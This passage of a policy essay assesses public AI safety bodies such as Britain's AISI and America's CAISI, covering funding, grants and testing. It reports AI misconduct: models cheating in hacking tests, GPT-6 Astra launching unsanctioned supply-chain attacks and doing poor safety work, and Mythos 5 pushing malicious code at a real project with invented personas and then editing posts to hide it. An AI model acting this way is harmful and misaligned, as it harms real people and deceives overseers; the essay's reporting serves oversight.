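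Prizes leave the risk of failure with the researchers. A team with an 80% chance of developing the $50 million cheating detector would need a prize of at least $62.5 million to expect to cover its costs. If several teams enter, each needs a larger prize because its chance of winning is lower, and some will duplicate each other's work. Teams without savings cannot enter unless someone pays them along the way. But the government pays nothing if everyone fails, and it doesn't have to guess which team is best.

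Prizes need a goal that the funder can define in advance. IFP recommends them for verification technology, such as equipment that would let inspectors tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only answering users. A second team could test each entry by trying to fool it. Nobody could write such a test for "understand what models want", so grants are better suited to exploratory research.

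A promise to buy works like a prize spread over many sales, so the producer earns more only if people use the product. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The same approach would fit the tuberculosis tool that no company would build because village clinics could pay only $3 per patient. Its developer would fall $20 million short over five million patients, so promising an extra $4 per patient would let it break even. If the tool proved useless, the clinics would not use it and the donor would pay almost nothing.

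### Doing the work in government

A public testing body has nothing to sell, can compare models from different companies, and can use classified knowledge about weapons that private testers may not see. Its main difficulty is hiring. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, lists low government salaries, demands for political loyalty, and layers of managers that put off people used to working independently. He suggests borrowing specialists from universities and non-profits, which would keep paying most of their salaries.

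IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI and, in an earlier proposal, a staff of 184. Together, these figures come to about $457,000 per person, including computing and equipment, so money would no longer be the main obstacle. But a testing body can only report what it finds, so a developer under pressure can still release the model unless another agency can act on the findings.

The most ambitious option is for a government to build advanced AI itself, which could encourage private developers to be more cautious if the project put safety ahead of speed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) advises such a project to keep checking whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and to remain able to change course if it is not. Marsh fears that the project would concentrate power and that governments would run it less competently than companies run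 theirs. He doubts that an American project would solve alignment unless its leaders made alignment a priority. A government project would also do nothing by itself to slow other countries.

Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* describes the aims of Apertus, Switzerland's public AI model, as openness and independence from foreign companies, and reports six million downloads in a year. The federal government is contributing 20 million francs up to 2028 (Swissinfo's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz*), less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025, so the model cannot influence the race at the frontier. Apertus is not a safety project of this kind, but it is useful for safety research because outsiders can examine everything down to the training data. Switzerland may have more influence on other countries' rules when it hosts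 the next international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 (Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026)).

### Measures that cost little if the danger proves small

Officials who cannot tell how dangerous AI will be can look for measures that are worth having either way. IFP answered the July statement by employees of AI companies with 23 recommendations chosen on this principle. Each was meant to address only serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, cost little or bring other benefits if the danger proves small, avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

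Five of the recommendations differ in how safe they are as choices, judged by the third criterion and then by what happens if the danger is large.

| Recommendation | If the danger proves small | If the danger proves large |
|---|---|---|
| $84 million a year for CAISI | Better tests for ordinary faults and hacking | The government notices sooner |
| Better defences against biological threats | Still useful against natural epidemics | Fewer deaths if someone uses AI to make a pathogen |
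| A data centre that inspectors can fully verify | Mostly wasted | An agreement with China becomes easier |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Lost sales and worse relations with China | A longer lead, or a more determined rival |
| More electricity and data centres | Cheaper AI | Possibly a faster race |

The first two are easy to defend. At $10 million per life, CAISI's budget would be worth spending if it prevented eight or nine deaths a year. The verifiable data centre is a reasonable gamble if the government starts with a small prototype. Export controls are harder to defend as a cheap precaution, and Marsh reports that opinions about them differ even within the AI Futures Project. More electricity and data centres would be welcome if AI is fairly safe, but if it is dangerous, they could bring the danger sooner. IFP includes both to extend the American lead and give the government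 more time, which makes sense only if the government uses the lead to slow down.

Incident reporting probably offers the most benefit for the effort of any measure on the list. IFP notes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. A report takes a company a few days of staff time, and other developers can use it to check their own systems, as Anthropic did in July.

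IFP does not recommend a slowdown now. It wants CAISI to work out with developers which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. They would also plan how developers would move staff and computing power to safety work or serving customers if they reached that point. Such a plan is easy to write, but it has no force unless someone can make developers follow it.

Congress may not supply that force soon. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November elections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican members of the House. Wiblin thinks that security against theft of model weights, protection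 for whistleblowers and incident reporting could attract large majorities in both parties. He also suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Congress could fund CAISI through those bills too, and there is a case for seeking that money first, because trained testers take years to recruit and no power to block a release will work without them.

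## What public safety bodies have achieved and where they have failed

There is now some practical evidence, as well as theory, for the claim that governments can improve on what companies do about safety on their own. Britain and the United States each set up a body to test frontier models in 2023, and Britain also pays for alignment research. Their record includes useful findings and one serious accident.

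### Britain's testing institute

In 2025 the British government awarded AISI £240 million over four years. DSIT (2025), the ministry that runs the institute, planned to provide £60 million a year from 2026/27 "to maintain current operations", 9% less than the £66 million it gave the institute for 2025/26. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy what £55 million bought in 2025/26.

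In October 2026, after the summer's incidents, the government added £120 million to the institute's funding, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gave no timetable, but if the institute spends the money over three years, its budget will rise to about £100 million a year.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers let the institute test some models before release. In 2025, for example, it put an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 through simulated situations in which the model could misbehave. Developers also let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so that it can measure what a model is able to do.

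UK AISI has reported some findings that developers had little reason to publish. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 study that found models cheating in all of the institute's tests of hacking skill. In September, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra launched unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. The institute has also published an automated way to get past the best-defended models' safeguards.

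AISI can also compare rival companies' models. In 2026 it estimated that recent open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking skill by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials considering a slowdown need that estimate, and they have more reason to trust it from a public body than from a company describing its own lead.

It is harder to tell whether the findings changed what companies did. AISI published the GPT-6 Astra result on 28 September, weeks after the model went on sale. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that same day, but outsiders can't tell whether the institute's work had anything to do with it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for testing models' alignment. AISI used such tests in April to check whether models would sabotage safety research, a failure that later worried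 OpenAI. But OpenAI's own staff noticed, in August, that Astra was doing poor work on safety research.

### The American body and its voluntary arrangement

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has a budget of about $10 million a year. AISI's planned £60 million a year is worth about $80 million, or about eight times as much, at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million).

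CAISI has nonetheless secured access to models from every major American developer. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's tests cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI and AISI have also shared work, including a joint test in July 2026 that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

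In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave national security agencies 30 days to examine the models most capable of hacking before their release. Participation is voluntary, and the government cannot use the review to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished the detailed framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

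The White House invited AI companies to review its framework for testing AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the text had still not been released to the public by September. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the tests were demanding.

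The review could not stop a release, but export controls could, and in June they had forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is Britain's main grant programme for safety research. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

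More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. The winners include a project at LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, to build an AI system with little drive to act on its own. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes how the institute planned to choose projects to fund. Applicants first sent a short proposal, including a problem statement of up to 500 words. Reviewers judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted teams then spent four weeks improving their plans with an AISI adviser. A panel that excluded those advisers assessed the full applications, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria.

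The process has some weak points. The timetable allowed one week for the first stage, which meant handling more than 110 of the 800 applications a day. Successful teams are paid monthly in arrears, with advances only in exceptional cases, which is hard on small groups without savings. Bengio's organisation received a grant, and he also sits on the project's advisory board, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The grant is no surprise, since he is one of the field's leading researchers, but a public funder should explain how it keeps advisers away from decisions about their own projects.

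Results are only beginning to appear. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), received funding from the Alignment Project and the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. It examines a technique for shaping a model's values after its basic training on text and before its training as an assistant. Testing whether such a technique holds up is useful to every developer that might adopt it, but one paper is little evidence of how well a £27 million programme is working.

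The government promised a second round for summer 2026. The project has since closed applications and says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had planned to apply lost at least a year, which matters because the field is short of trained people.

### Knowledge that rivals produce together

Public bodies have also organised work that no single company had reason to pay for. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and AISI has coordinated, gives governments a common account of the evidence. More than 100 experts produced the second edition, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. If a company wrote a similar report, its rivals and their governments would have good reason to distrust it.

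Singapore brought researchers together in May 2026 to agree on what the field should study next. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei took part as individuals. This is some evidence that American and Chinese researchers can cooperate on safety while their companies compete.

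The document covers so much, from fake sexual images to loss of control, that a funder could use it to justify almost any safety project. Its most useful conclusion for officials is that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. For sexual abuse images, the contributors wrote that the science is fairly mature and the main obstacles are common standards and adoption. More grants alone would not remove those obstacles.

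### The July 2026 accident

In late July, AISI caused an accident much like the ones it was meant to help companies avoid. It was testing seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where models practise hacking. The testers had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took on the live internet in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

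In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that some attempts had failed only because people were vigilant.

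AISI bears much of the responsibility. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agents to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, and AISI did not monitor the tests as they ran. It also had two recent warnings. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published its finding that models cheated in all its hacking tests, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still safe.

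AISI responded faster than OpenAI had in the same month. An alarm about unusual traffic went off on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI published its account a week later. Critics mocked the institute for leaving internet access open, but Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, praised its work, according to *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI released some of the prompts from its test, which helps outsiders check its account. But it did not name the other five models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so outsiders cannot tell which ones behaved well.

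AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately and published on the same day in October. AISI replayed the situation in a simulation and repeatedly edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in cases where it agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but less often.

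Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from a chosen point in the original run. The model began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% applies only to that point and is much higher than the rate across whole tests.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two investigations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often detect that they are being tested. A company about to sell shares would naturally prefer the first explanation, so a second investigator with no product to sell was valuable.

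AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default, and testers must justify any access. It also planned a review by METR. The October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the unit is independent of AISI, it could also investigate any future accident at the institute.

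The accident is a clear government failure, and it weakens any argument that public testers are more careful than private ones. It doesn't show that companies would do better without public testers, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the same kind of mistake that summer.

### Dependence on companies

AISI can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. A company that disliked a result could offer less time with the next model, and the institute could not force it to do otherwise. Access also depends on Washington. After the American export controls in June, the British government began to study what losing access to American models would cost, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

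Britain is becoming more dependent on the companies' money as well. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies value this gift at the price customers pay, it costs them less than £200 million. If the lab builds its methods around their models, it may also find it hard to criticise the two companies or switch to other models.

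So far AISI has not been lenient with the companies that support the Alignment Project. In the autumn of 2026 it published unflattering results about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI has said that its money does not influence which projects win, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. This is credible for the first round, because OpenAI joined as AISI announced the winners. But outsiders cannot see results that the institute chose not to publish. A legal right of access, like the one the European Commission now has, would address this problem more reliably than good relations do.

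### Pay and politics

AISI's recruitment shows that early access and a public purpose can attract good people despite low government pay. But developers have strong reasons to hire them away, and the institute does not publish how many leave.

American politics has been a more visible obstacle to hiring than pay. In 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run CAISI. The administration pushed him out after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which they were in dispute. Few experts will give up as much for a government job if they expect to be treated this way.

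The Trump administration had already renamed the body CAISI in 2025, dropping the word "safety". In 2026 it renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But CAISI still tests models for the same main dangers and now covers more developers. Its position is fragile because no law makes it permanent.

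AISI also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in 2025. It survived a change of governing party and received more money afterwards. But it is still part of a ministry, so a later government could redirect it without a vote in Parliament.

### Research that also makes AI stronger

Some public safety research may speed up the technology it is meant to make safer. In one Alignment Project grant, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose outcome is easier to predict. They will also test whether a change to the method makes training faster and produces better models. Developers would want those gains even if they did not care about predictability.

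Publishing the method would at least make it available to every developer, so no single company would gain a lead, but the whole industry might still move faster. None of the five selection criteria covers this risk. AISI could add a sixth and ask applicants to estimate how much their work would help someone who cared only about building stronger models. It need not reject every project that would speed up development, since a large gain in safety may justify a small increase in speed.

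### Whether public money replaces private money

Five American companies plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, roughly 9,200 times the combined annual budgets of AISI and CAISI (about $90 million). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the company spending covers data centres for every purpose, while the public budgets fund testers and researchers.

A fairer comparison is between two funds that both pay outside researchers to work on safety. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and charities started in late 2023, has just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The government-led Alignment Project has £27 million (about $36 million), or 3.6 times as much. Without OpenAI's contribution, it would have about $29 million, or 2.9 times as much. The public share is smaller still, because other companies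 and charities also contributed. Developers may also make separate grants. Even so, the government-led fund raised considerably more than the industry's joint fund.

Companies could still cut their own safety spending when governments step in. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending draws in £2 of private research spending on average, but that covers all kinds of research, and AI safety may be different. The grants are small, which limits the possible damage. Even if companies cut their safety budgets by the Alignment Project's full $36 million, the cut would equal only 11% to 14% of what Anthropic alone probably spent on computing for safety in the first half of 2026.

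### Rules that suit the largest companies

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. He calls the result "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues. According to Kahn, Sacks expects approval queues to delay models while China goes ahead without the same limits.

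The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that only rich companies could afford independent tests and complicated compliance rules. It also argues that limits on open-weight models would push customers towards companies like Anthropic, which sell access to closed models. The article compares this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

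Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Restaurants do not need approval for each new dish, though, which weakens the comparison.

A testing fee that Anthropic would hardly notice could cripple a start-up. When a public body runs the tests at its own expense, the start-up spends time but no money on them.

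That time depends on how many testers the government employs. If each test occupies a team for four weeks, an agency with three teams can test 39 models a year. If developers submit 60, 21 will still be waiting at the end of the year. With six teams, the agency could test all 60. Sacks's warning is therefore most convincing for an agency with CAISI's present budget, and more funding would address much of his concern.

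The charge is harder to answer for open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model that fails a later test, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule that lets officials reverse a release therefore favours companies that sell closed models, even if it is meant to be neutral.

AISI and CAISI have so far had little chance to protect large companies in this way, because neither can impose rules. The industry does like AISI. techUK, the British technology trade body, welcomed the institute's extra £120 million, which it had requested (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). Companies may value AISI's expertise, or they may prefer a tester that cannot stop them. Their reaction to a proposal to give AISI that power would show which matters more.

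### What a fair evaluation would measure

Counting reports, tests and grants shows how busy a public body is. To find out whether the body makes AI safer, an evaluator would have to compare what happened with what would probably have happened without it.

| What to measure | What would count in the body's favour | What outsiders can see now |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found before release | The developer had missed them and then changed or delayed the model | Many of the faults, but rarely what the developer did next |
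| Quality of access | Testers get enough time and no company withdraws after a bad result | That access is voluntary |
| Staff | Experienced testers stay for several years | AISI's recruitment, but not its departures |
| Accidents | Few, quickly found and fully disclosed | The July 2026 report |
| Research grants | Funded projects achieve more than similar projects without a grant | The winners and some early papers |

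The Alignment Project offers an unusually good opportunity to measure how much public grants add, because AISI shortlisted 101 teams and funded only 60. Suppose that in three years 45 of the 60 funded teams (75%) have produced a method that other researchers use, and 20 of the 41 rejected teams (49%) have done so with other money. The grants would then have added about 16 successful projects, at about £1.7 million each, and the other 29 or so would probably have succeeded anyway. The real effect could be smaller, since the panel presumably chose the stronger teams. Comparing the teams that only just won with those that only just lost would reduce this bias.

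Nobody appears to have published such an evaluation of AISI, CAISI or the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project's staff review each team's final report to check whether the team did what it promised, but they don't check whether the grant was necessary. METR's planned review concerns a single accident. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines whether government departments spend money well, could carry out a wider evaluation without relying on AI companies for income. It would have to start soon, while the unsuccessful applicants are still easy to trace and AISI still has records of what it told developers before each release.
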